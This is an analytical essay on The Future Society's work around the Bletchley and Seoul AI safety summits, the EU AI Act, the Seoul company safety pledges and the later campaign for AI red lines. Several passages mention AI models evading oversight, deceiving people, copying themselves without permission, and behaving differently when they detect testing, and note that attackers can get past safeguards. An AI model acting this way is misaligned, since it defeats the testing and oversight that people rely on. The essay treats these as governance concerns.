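# The Future Society and the AI safety summits from Bletchley to Seoul

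## The organisation and the two summits

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit think tank that works on the governance of artificial intelligence in the United States and Europe. It was active around the first two international summits on AI safety: the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together in May 2024. The promises that governments and companies made at both summits were not legally binding, and much of TFS's work in this period concerned how to ensure that such promises were kept. TFS is easily confused with the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit whose recommendations for the summits are better known.

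### The Future Society

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government and was its chief executive until December 2023, according to his staff profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*. Nicolas Moës then led TFS as executive director, so its leadership changed between the two summits. Miailhe went on to run PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that evaluates AI models. TFS began as an incubator inside the Harvard school and later became an independent nonprofit, according to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups. It worked with EU policymakers from 2018 and returned to US federal and state policy in 2023. It also helped the governments of Ghana, Tunisia and Rwanda with their AI policies.

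The Future Society (TFS) was a small organisation. InfluenceWatch gives its revenue as $996,245 in 2020 and $755,388 in 2021, some of it from foundation grants. The 2021 figure is from two years before the Bletchley summit, and TFS may well have grown since.

In *The Future Society*, a listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, TFS describes its mission as aligning artificial intelligence through better governance. Its definition of governance includes laws, regulations, global principles, technical standards and companies' own policies, so its field includes voluntary pledges like those companies made in Seoul.

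Much of its work takes the form of policy papers. Five weeks before Bletchley, on 27 September 2023, it published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint for the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which was then still under negotiation. The paper deals with general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks. TFS proposed three tiers of duties:

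- The most capable models ("Type II", from about 10 providers at the time) would carry the full list of requirements.
- Other general-purpose models ("Type I", about 14 providers, six of which also made Type II models) would carry part of the list.
- The generative AI systems that more than 400 providers offered would carry the least.

The tiers differ in how general a model's capabilities are, which TFS thought a fairly good predictor of risk. Generality is hard to measure, so TFS suggested using the computing power spent on training as a stand-in until a better measure was available. Developers know that figure in advance because it is a large part of their costs. The top tier covers roughly the models that the summits would discuss, but TFS wanted the duties on them written into law.

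TFS also runs consultations. For the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series, it gathered the views of more than 200 experts from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations. Its project partners, including the French Digital Council and the civic platform Make.org, helped involve more than 10,000 citizens, as TFS and its partners reported in *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

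The best-known event of The Future Society (TFS) is the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law that it co-founded in 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) reported that about 80 participants met in Greece for the first edition to discuss whether the AI tools then entering legal practice worked as intended and whether the people using them were competent to do so. The subject has widened considerably since. The fifth edition, held in Washington four weeks after Bletchley, covered the risks of foundation models and generative AI, according to the press release *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023). TFS still organises the event, and its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) records that the seventh edition brought 140 people to London in December 2025.

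### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 ministers, heads of government, company executives, academics and civil society representatives met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The declaration supplied the term both summits used for their subject, frontier AI. The signatories used it to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. Because the standard rises as models improve, a frontier model of November 2023 may no longer qualify a year later. The definition also gives no number, whereas TFS's blueprint had proposed training compute as a measure.

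The signatories distinguished deliberate misuse from failures of control, in which a system does not act as people intend, and they named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Under their agenda, countries would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and each would develop its own policies to address them, working together "as appropriate".

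The declaration sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, creates no oversight body, and contains no deadline beyond the expectation of meeting again in 2024. It gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the signatories only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the declaration calls on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, but its wording does not go that far. The United States and China probably would not both have signed a declaration that contained much more.

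A number of countries and the leading developers reached a separate agreement on testing on the second day. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it in its opening lines as state-led testing of the next generation of models before their release, but the terms it gives later are looser. Participating countries committed themselves, "depending on their circumstances", to developing public-sector evaluation and safety research. The companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Neither commitment specifies who decides whether a test was good enough, or what happens if a model fails it.

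The summit's most tangible legacy was the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain used the summit to launch what it called the world's first. The British institute was to evaluate existing systems, carry out basic safety research and share information with other countries, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Companies at the summit promised to work with it on testing before release.

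The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) dates the American institute's founding to November 2023, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, following President Biden's October executive order on AI. TechRepublic dates its formal establishment to February 2024. The government probably announced the institute in November and set it up over the winter. Neither the British nor the American institute was a regulator, and neither could order a company to hold back a model.

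Bletchley also led to a scientific report on what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing, and a panel that included representatives of the participating countries advised on it. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for Seoul. The full version followed in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page.

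Participants had raised bolder ideas, and the British chair listed eight of them for later summits. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Another proposal was that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, and require it to pass set gates before deployment. Others wanted governments to begin testing early in training. The summit agreed to none of these ideas, but the list shows that binding rules, which TFS was about to press for in Washington, already had supporters inside the summit.

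### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was smaller, and its organisers billed it as a "mini summit". On 21 May 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a leaders' session by video. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Allen and Adamson saw some merit in the complaint that these additions diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, but they still judged the summit's results substantial.

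Governments adopted three texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The signatories of the first, the Seoul Declaration, were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Most of it is general. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, supported creating more safety institutes, and recognised that organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI have a particular responsibility.

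The same governments annexed a more practical Statement of Intent on AI safety science. It lists steps they "may" take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, building evaluations and data sets, and pooling technical resources. It ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (AISI Network). In *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, TFS treats the network as launched in Seoul. The members' own mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), dates the launch to their first meeting, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The later date fits the Seoul wording better, since the governments had expressed only an ambition to develop a network.

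By then, CSIS noted, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced AI safety institutes, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office, set up under the AI Act, would do the same job for Europe.

The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, went furthest on severe risks. The ministers singled out two dangers. A frontier model might give real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Bletchley had produced nothing as specific as a risk threshold, which is a level of risk that a government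 or company declares intolerable without further safeguards.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, nearly as many as had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, Ireland and China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul. China, which was invited only to the ministers' meeting, signed none of the three Seoul texts.

Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East also adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges on risk thresholds and safety frameworks. The heads of government did no more than "note" these pledges in their own declaration.

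Nothing that governments or companies agreed at either summit was legally binding. The wording reflects this, as the signatories affirm, recognise, encourage, resolve and intend. A company that broke its Seoul commitments faced embarrassment at most, unless a national law required the same thing.

### Timeline, November 2023 to November 2024

After Seoul, TFS made its fullest statements on what the summits had achieved. In November 2024 it published interim findings from 84 experts for the French summit. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, it published *Weaving a Safety Net*, a report on how the safety institutes could work together.

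| Date | Official events | The Future Society |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit: declaration, testing plan, scientific report commissioned; Britain launches its safety institute and the United States announces one | |
| 30 November–1 December 2023 | | Fifth Athens Roundtable, Washington |
| December 2023 | | Miailhe's time as chief executive ends |
| February 2024 | NIST formally establishes the US institute | |
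| May 2024 | Interim scientific report appears | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit: declaration, Statement of Intent, ministerial statement, company pledges | |
| 23 October 2024 | New Zealand joins the Bletchley Declaration | |
| November 2024 | | Interim findings for the French summit; *Weaving a Safety Net* |
| 21 November 2024 | AISI Network holds its first meeting, San Francisco | |

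## Between the summits: the case for binding law

The Future Society (TFS) was probably not at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit opened, has 46 entries under academia and civil society, including the Future of Life Institute but not TFS. The list names only organisations, so someone from TFS could have attended under another affiliation. TFS also appears to have published no position on the summit at the time. Its press release of 13 November, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington*, mentions the summit only in a list of the year's events, alongside congressional hearings and China's rules on generative AI.

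TFS focused on legislation that autumn and winter. It worked mostly in Brussels, where the EU was finalizing its AI Act, and spent two days in Washington.

### Tiered rules for general-purpose AI

The three tiers in TFS's September blueprint for the AI Act depend on the distinction between a model and the systems that other companies build on it. TFS thought most definitions then in use had blurred this distinction. A firm that sells a legal chatbot, for instance, may have bought the underlying model from a much larger developer. If the law treats the two companies alike, the chatbot firm takes on duties for a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect. TFS wanted to separate models from systems so that each company's burden would be proportionate to the risk.

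TFS based its list of duties on seven challenges that it found mostly in general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from how models generalise to misuse and the concentration of power. It added proposals on enforcement, open-source models, the division of responsibility along the supply chain, and combinations of models. Rules on combinations matter for any scheme with a cut-off, since without them a developer might join several smaller models together and stay in a lower tier.

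A few weeks later, Google took the opposite side in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), warning the negotiators against a framework with many overlapping layers of strict obligations. It thought the concepts separating the tiers were unclear and the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a new field. It also objected to making large changes to the bill without properly assessing their effects, and asked the negotiators to drop a planned tier for "general purpose systems at scale".

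Google was commenting on the negotiators' drafts, and some of its complaints do not apply well to TFS's version. TFS had offered definitions, and its lower tiers carry only some of the top tier's requirements, so a developer would not face several competing sets of rules for the same model. The doubt about proxies is harder to answer. Training compute measures what a model cost to make, but it is only indirectly linked to danger, and that link may weaken as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. TFS had partly conceded this by proposing compute only as a stand-in. Google also had an obvious interest in the outcome, because it was one of the companies a top tier would most likely cover.

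The EU institutions were divided. Parliament wanted the developers of all foundation models to make public disclosures, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct because it feared for young European firms. The Commission proposed tiered obligations, and the December 2023 compromise adopted this approach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that all providers of general-purpose models have some obligations, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more.

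That is close to what TFS had asked for, but it is weak evidence of TFS's influence, since the Commission was arguing for tiers inside the negotiations and would have had far more influence than a small think tank.

### The Athens Roundtable in Washington

While those talks continued, TFS held the fifth Athens Roundtable at George Washington University, on 30 November and 1 December 2023. Its co-hosts included the OECD and UNESCO, both of which had been on the Bletchley list, along with the World Bank, the engineering association IEEE, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis and two American law firms. Two of the university's research institutes also took part, and the Greek embassy was patron. Anyone could follow the Roundtable online, whereas Bletchley had been open only to invited guests.

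IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), a notice from one of the two university institutes, sets out two questions for the meeting. The first was how to govern foundation models and generative AI from development to deployment, using safety assessments, security measures and regulation. The second was how international coordination and new institutions could withstand geopolitical and market pressure while protecting fundamental rights. Homo Digitalis (2023) also listed evaluation, compliance and enforcement among the themes.

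The organisers worried about the companies as well as their models. George Washington University's announcement, *Athens Roundtable* (2023), lists as concerns the growing power of large technology firms and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. At Bletchley, governments had relied on those firms to cooperate with testing.

George Washington University's *GW Hosts The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023) lists Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, among the speakers. It also lists Yoshua Bengio, by then in charge of the scientific report Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, and Elham Tabassi of NIST, the agency about to set up the American safety institute.

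Five members of Congress spoke, all Democrats: Senators Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and Representatives Yvette Clarke and Sara Jacobs. According to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023), they stressed that federal rules would need bipartisan support. Schatz had introduced bills that would put labels on material made with AI and let a federal commission work out how to regulate the technology, the approach Congress took to radio and television in the 1930s. Klobuchar was working with two Republicans and another Democrat to ban deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections. Blumenthal drew a lesson from social media, where he thought Congress had failed to protect privacy or to stop a few companies from amassing power.

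These proposals, on matters such as labels and election deepfakes, dealt with much more ordinary problems than the Bletchley agenda, which was concerned with risks such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon. The proposals were also the lawmakers' own. TFS was vaguer in its press release, where it wanted governments to "act on these policy windows" and adopt effective governance mechanisms. The speakers and themes it chose suggest that it had legislation in mind, but it was much more specific in Brussels.

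### The AI Act and the Bletchley promises

The AI Act compromise still needed formal approval from the member states and the European Parliament. On 30 January 2024, The Future Society published *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act*, which urged both to approve it. TFS put fundamental rights first, praising the Act's bans on social scoring and on manipulative or subliminal AI, as well as its limits on biometric categorisation. It then turned to general-purpose models, where the Act addresses many of the same issues as the Bletchley summit.

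| Subject | What TFS endorsed in the AI Act | What Bletchley had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory testing and evaluation of models with systemic risk | Companies' agreement to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models |
| Cybersecurity | Mandatory security measures for models with systemic risk | Recognition that frontier AI creates risks in cybersecurity |
| Openness | Technical documentation and a summary of training data for every general-purpose model | Encouragement to developers to be open about their plans |
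| Public oversight | An AI Office inside the European Commission, which adapts policy as the technology changes | National safety institutes without regulatory powers |
| Independent expertise | A panel that develops methods for evaluating powerful models and helps oversee them | A scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI |

The difference is clearest for testing. After Bletchley, a developer could decide for itself which tests were appropriate and whether to act on a bad result, but under the Act it breaks the law if it skips the required testing. However, TFS did not specify in its statement who should carry out the tests, and a duty that developers can meet by testing their own models is weaker than one that requires an outside examiner. The expert panel partly addresses this weakness, because its members are independent and help decide how to measure a model's capabilities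 and risks.

On cybersecurity, the Bletchley signatories were mainly worried about the harm people could do with AI, whereas the Act requires developers to secure their models.

Binding duties also had disadvantages. The EU can set rules only for its own market, while the governments at Bletchley included the United States and China. The law was also slow. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 21 months after Bletchley. They include some that TFS had not singled out in its statement, such as a copyright policy for every model and, for models with systemic risk, notifying the Commission and reporting incidents. A company could begin voluntary testing with the British institute without waiting for these duties to apply.

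TFS's main argument about timing was that if the Act were rejected, citizens would go without protection while they waited for a replacement, which it estimated would take at least two more years. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect compromise, and the Act's eventual start date suggests that TFS was not exaggerating how long European law takes.

TFS's claim that industry groups, small businesses, civil society and academics "overwhelmingly" favoured the Act was less well supported. The Council had wanted self-regulation for foundation models only weeks earlier, and Google had opposed parts of the draft in October. TFS's evidence on small businesses was more concrete. It cited the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association that had welcomed the Act's official guidance and its regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under a regulator's supervision.

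### Present harms and a global agency

Other organisations had also called for binding rules around the time of Bletchley, and TFS's position is easier to see beside two of them.

On the summit's first day, seven organisations and five individuals among the civil society participants issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The signatories accepted that frontier models might cause harm but wanted governments to begin with the harm existing systems were already doing to workers, migrants and people who depend on social benefits. They pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other problems. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones on independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They argued that enforceable rules worked better than voluntary measures and that companies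 should not be allowed to "mark their own homework". They also believed that a country without regulators for today's systems would be badly prepared for more powerful ones.

TFS did not sign the communiqué, but this is not evidence of its views, because the statement came from people who had attended the summit.

The Future of Life Institute had sent its proposals to the British government on 10 September, six months after its open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked the participating countries to set up a working group to design a new global agency. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards (including limits on dangerous capabilities) and help with enforcement. Britain would act as its temporary secretariat. At home, governments would require independent audits before a developer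 released a potentially dangerous model, forbid the release of any model that failed, and license large training runs.

The two camps had different priorities, but their proposals overlapped. Both wanted independent testing backed by law, and the Future of Life Institute proposed a summit session on harms that had already happened, citing Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

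TFS stood between them on which harms to address first. It praised the AI Act both for protecting citizens from social scoring and for its testing of the most powerful models, and did not ask governments to finish one before starting the other. Its institutional proposals were more modest than the Future of Life Institute's. TFS supported an office inside the European Commission, backed by law and with a defined territory, but did not call for a global agency in either its blueprint or its January statement. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a European office (*FLI AI Act Trilogues*, 2023), so the two disagreed mostly about how much further to go. A global agency could have covered developers outside the scope of EU law, but it would have needed the consent of governments that would agree only to voluntary terms at Bletchley.

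### Britain's reasons for waiting

The British government took a different approach from the EU. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) describes it as "pro-innovation", sector-specific and reliant on existing regulators. The government set out its planned bills in the King's Speech of November 2023, a few days after Bletchley. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted that the House of Commons science and technology committee was among those who criticised the lack of AI regulation. The programme did contain a bill on automated vehicles, which fits the sector-by-sector approach.

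The UK Government's reasoning was partly about the need for evidence. Its chair's statement from Bletchley recorded the participants' view that future decisions on AI safety must be based on appropriate evidence to keep the public's trust. The new institute and the scientific report were ways of collecting that evidence.

The other part concerned the form that rules should take. The government preferred to regulate outcomes and leave the choice of technology open. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations before the event, reports supporters' argument that rules for a particular technique soon go out of date, while guidelines about outcomes leave room to experiment. Participants also warned that complex rules and compliance costs would favour the technology giants over start-ups. Officials attached a disclaimer that these views were not government policy,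 so they are only an indirect guide to ministers' own reasons.

TFS does not seem to have answered the British government directly, but its proposals for the EU address most of these points. To keep the rules from going out of date, it wanted regulators to revise the measure that sorts models into tiers, and it welcomed an AI Office that could adapt policy. To protect small firms, it proposed putting the heaviest duties on about ten providers. The expert panel would keep developing ways to evaluate models after the law passed, so legislators did not need to settle every scientific question beforehand.

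The British approach also had a problem with general-purpose models. A medicines or finance regulator can police what a model does in its own field, but the same model may be used in hundreds of fields, and a flaw that arises in training falls under no single regulator. TFS's tiers put the duty on the developer, who is best placed to find and correct such a flaw. Britain's case for waiting is stronger on the thresholds, because nobody in 2023 had a well-tested way to predict a model's danger from its training compute.

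## The safety pledges companies made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, although China's government signed none of the Seoul texts. More companies joined later, and the UK government last added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories in all.

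In Brussels, TFS had wanted the law to set requirements for the developers of the most capable models, but the Seoul pledges left the developers to set most of those requirements themselves.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, sets out three intended outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders about how they do it.

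The pledges mainly concern risk management. Under them, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets risk thresholds, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It describes the safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

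The accountability pledges require a company to follow its own rules and assign people and resources to doing so. The openness pledges require it to publish how it is carrying out its commitments, but it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It must also explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its models and its compliance, a requirement it could meet by stating that none are.

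Each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, less than nine months later. The pledges set no other deadline. Companies may later change their approach if they publish their reasons.

The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws), guarding unreleased model weights against theft, and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

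### How a company applies a threshold

Suppose a company fears that its new model could help novices plan a biological attack. It decides that the risk is intolerable if the model raises novices' success rate on a set of planning tasks by more than 10 percentage points. It then gives the tasks to 200 novices, half of whom are allowed to use the model. Of the 100 with the model, 30 succeed, compared with 5 of the 100 without it. The increase is 25 percentage points, so the model exceeds the threshold.

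The company adds filters that block dangerous answers and repeats the test with new volunteers. This time 12 of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 5 without it. The rise is 7 points, and the company may release the model.

| Step | In this example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | A rise of more than 10 points is intolerable | The company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
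| Test the model | 200 novices, half of them with the model | The company, which should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Add safeguards | Filters on dangerous answers | The company |
| Judge the remaining risk | A rise of 7 points is acceptable | The company |
| Release or withhold | Release | The company |
| Report | A public account, with more detail for the government | The company, within the limits on secrecy |

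With a threshold of 5 points, the company would have had to withhold the same model. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried to bypass the filters, because an attacker who can turn them off has the model that produced the 25-point rise.

The commitments somewhat limit a company's freedom to set its own thresholds. It must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a vague promise to avoid serious harm would not be enough. Thresholds should also fit the international agreements that the company's home government has joined. However, nothing in the text determines how strict a threshold must be.

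### The consultation for the Paris summit

TFS does not seem to have published its own statement on the pledges in 2024. The closest it came was *Delivering Solutions*, its interim report that November on its consultation for the Paris summit. The report presents the views of 84 experts, which are not necessarily TFS's, and names four shifts the experts thought AI governance needed.

TFS ran the consultation with Sciences Po's Tech & Global Affairs Innovation Hub, the AI & Society Institute, the French Digital Council and Make.org. They recruited people through an open online call, in English or French, from 18 September to 15 November 2024, according to Make.org's *AI and Democracy*. TFS led the expert part. By the final report, the number of experts had grown from 84 to more than 200, across five continents.

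The Future Society reported several findings that bear on the Seoul pledges:

- The experts and citizens strongly supported concrete accountability measures, including an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" that would grade companies on their promises.
- They wanted clear thresholds for oversight.
- They called for new ways for civil society organisations and people from the Global South to take a meaningful part in AI governance.
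- They asked for international scientific cooperation on AI risks.

The report card would address a gap in the Seoul text, under which companies are expected to report on themselves but nobody is responsible for comparing the reports. It would still rely heavily on what companies chose to disclose, so a secretive company might be hard to grade.

Make.org separately asked citizens for ideas on making AI serve the public good and let them vote on one another's proposals. By the close of voting on 4 November, 11,661 participants had submitted 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, according to its results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*. Participants favoured using AI where its value was clear, such as in healthcare and climate action, over deploying it widely.

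An open call attracts people who already care about the subject, and neither group was a representative sample. Anyone who read neither English nor French would have struggled to take part. The experts came mostly from outside the industry, so most of the report card's supporters were people it would not grade. The consultation is good evidence that these ideas had support in civil society, but weak evidence of what the wider public or the companies thought.

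On 11 February 2025, The Future Society helped organise an official side event at the Paris summit on the role of civil society in global AI governance, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that co-organised it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the main programme's emphasis on AI's opportunities disappointed some civil society groups, and that the future of the company pledges became uncertain as the summits' focus shifted.

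### From company thresholds to red lines

By September 2025 TFS was asking governments to set limits themselves. With the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, it organised a campaign for red lines, or prohibitions that apply to every developer. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at the United Nations on 22 September, according to the campaign's press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed the call for governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached one.

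Members of the campaign explained the idea on the OECD's AI policy site in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which distinguishes red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces restricts how people use a system, though the system may be capable of surveillance. A red line on behaviour restricts how the system is designed. For instance, a model must refuse to help with biological weapons, whatever its user tells it to do. The developer would have to show before release that the model will comply with the red line.

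In the example of the novices, a company could not choose its own 10-point limit if the government had set such a red line. The rule would also bind companies that had not signed the pledges, and a company could not relax it by publishing its reasons. Most importantly, the developer would have to convince a regulator, whereas under the Seoul pledges it only has to convince itself. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, gives a democratic reason for this change, which is that how much risk is acceptable is a judgement about what a society is willing to bear.

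The two approaches are more alike in how they measure danger. A regulator enforcing a ban on help with biological weapons would still have to define "help" and decide how many failures in testing were too many. It would probably end up with a threshold similar to the company's, although it would have chosen the number itself.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. These would keep the conditional form of the company pledges, but individual developers would no longer set their own thresholds.

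### The closed dialogue in London

At the seventh Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025, The Future Society (TFS) examined how red lines might work in practice. A closed session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies, safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. TFS's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to anyone. TFS staff analysed anonymised transcripts with the help of a software platform. They caution that the specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

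The participants identified seven areas for red lines. Four were close to the summits' concerns about severe risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other three were manipulation and children's safety, autonomous weapons, and human rights. TFS's case for the AI Act had also combined rights with severe risks.

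Many participants worried that red lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could verify compliance, and the participants reached a strong consensus for compulsory pre-release testing by evaluators fully independent of the industry. They also favoured cryptographic commitments, in which a developer would make a tamper-proof record of a model's capabilities and limits before releasing it. This would expose some kinds of cheating, but the record would still be wrong if the developer's tests missed a dangerous capability.

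One proposal would create a regulated market for oversight:

1. Governments set the acceptable level of risk and the safety outcomes they require.
2. They license independent organisations of experts to check models.
3. Those organisations work out technical criteria and test each model against them.
4. A developer whose model fails faces real consequences, possibly including the loss of its operating licence.

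The participants compared this to UL Solutions, a company that certifies product safety. The comparison helps explain the division of labour, but electrical goods behave much more predictably than frontier models. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently after release, a problem the participants themselves raised under the heading of loss of control.

The participants also proposed a more modest use of the Seoul approach, in which regulators could begin by measuring whether companies respect the internal limits many of them already have. Future summits could then introduce specific red lines with basic commitments that build on the Seoul pledges. The participants broadly preferred gradual progress through procurement rules, sector regulation and model laws to waiting for an ambitious treaty. This plan is more cautious than the campaign's call for an international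 agreement within 15 months, and probably more realistic.

### Pledges or prohibitions

Voluntary pledges are quick to make. The Seoul companies made theirs more than 14 months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Such pledges can also cover countries that would not accept a shared law, and the Seoul signatories include companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the British government presented this wide membership as a precedent for global standards. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found some support for that hope in China, where companies' own AI safety commitments reflect the Seoul ones.

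Pledges can also make later legislation easier. Once a company has written down its thresholds, legislators can require it to keep to them without designing a scheme of their own. The London proposal to measure companies against their own limits relies on this. But a company that expects regulators to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less.

Red lines also have problems, starting with how to word them. If AI systems that seek power were banned, testing for violations would be difficult because a system that requests more computing power to finish a harmless task is also gaining resources. The campaign proposes describing one case that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely not, then studying further cases to narrow the grey area between them. Its members think self-replication, where a system copies itself without permission, would be easier to define because it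 involves identifiable actions.

This method is sensible, but their trial definition of power-seeking shows that much work remains. It covers any action that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, which could include installing a useful program.

Verification is harder still. The campaign's members ask whether today's developers could prove that a large language model will never cross a given red line, and answer "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are too opaque, and average results offer little assurance when attackers deliberately search for the one prompt that gets past the safeguards. The members say regulators should set the requirement anyway and leave developers to find a design that meets it. They argue that regulators treat nuclear power this way, requiring an operator to show that the chance of failure is extremely low even if nobody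 yet knows how to build such a plant.

The analogy supports placing the burden of proof on developers. But if "probably they cannot" is correct, a strict rule would keep many current models off the market until someone invented a safer kind. That might be worth it for biological weapons, but it would be much harder to justify for a long list of less serious behaviours, which is a good reason to set only a few red lines.

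This makes the objection about slower innovation more serious. Some participants in London expected governments to resist strict limits on AI in critical infrastructure because slow adoption could be costly, and to claim national security exemptions in the name of winning a race with China. They also expected companies to lobby against some of the red lines or threaten to withdraw their services.

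The campaign replies that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and that a disaster could block progress for generations. Common limits would also reduce the pressure on each company to cut corners before its rivals do. The argument about competition is the strongest, because it explains why a company might welcome a rule it would not adopt alone. But it works only if the rule binds all the main competitors, and the participants in London thought universal red lines on loss of control would first require the United States and China to cooperate.

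### Compliance by late 2026

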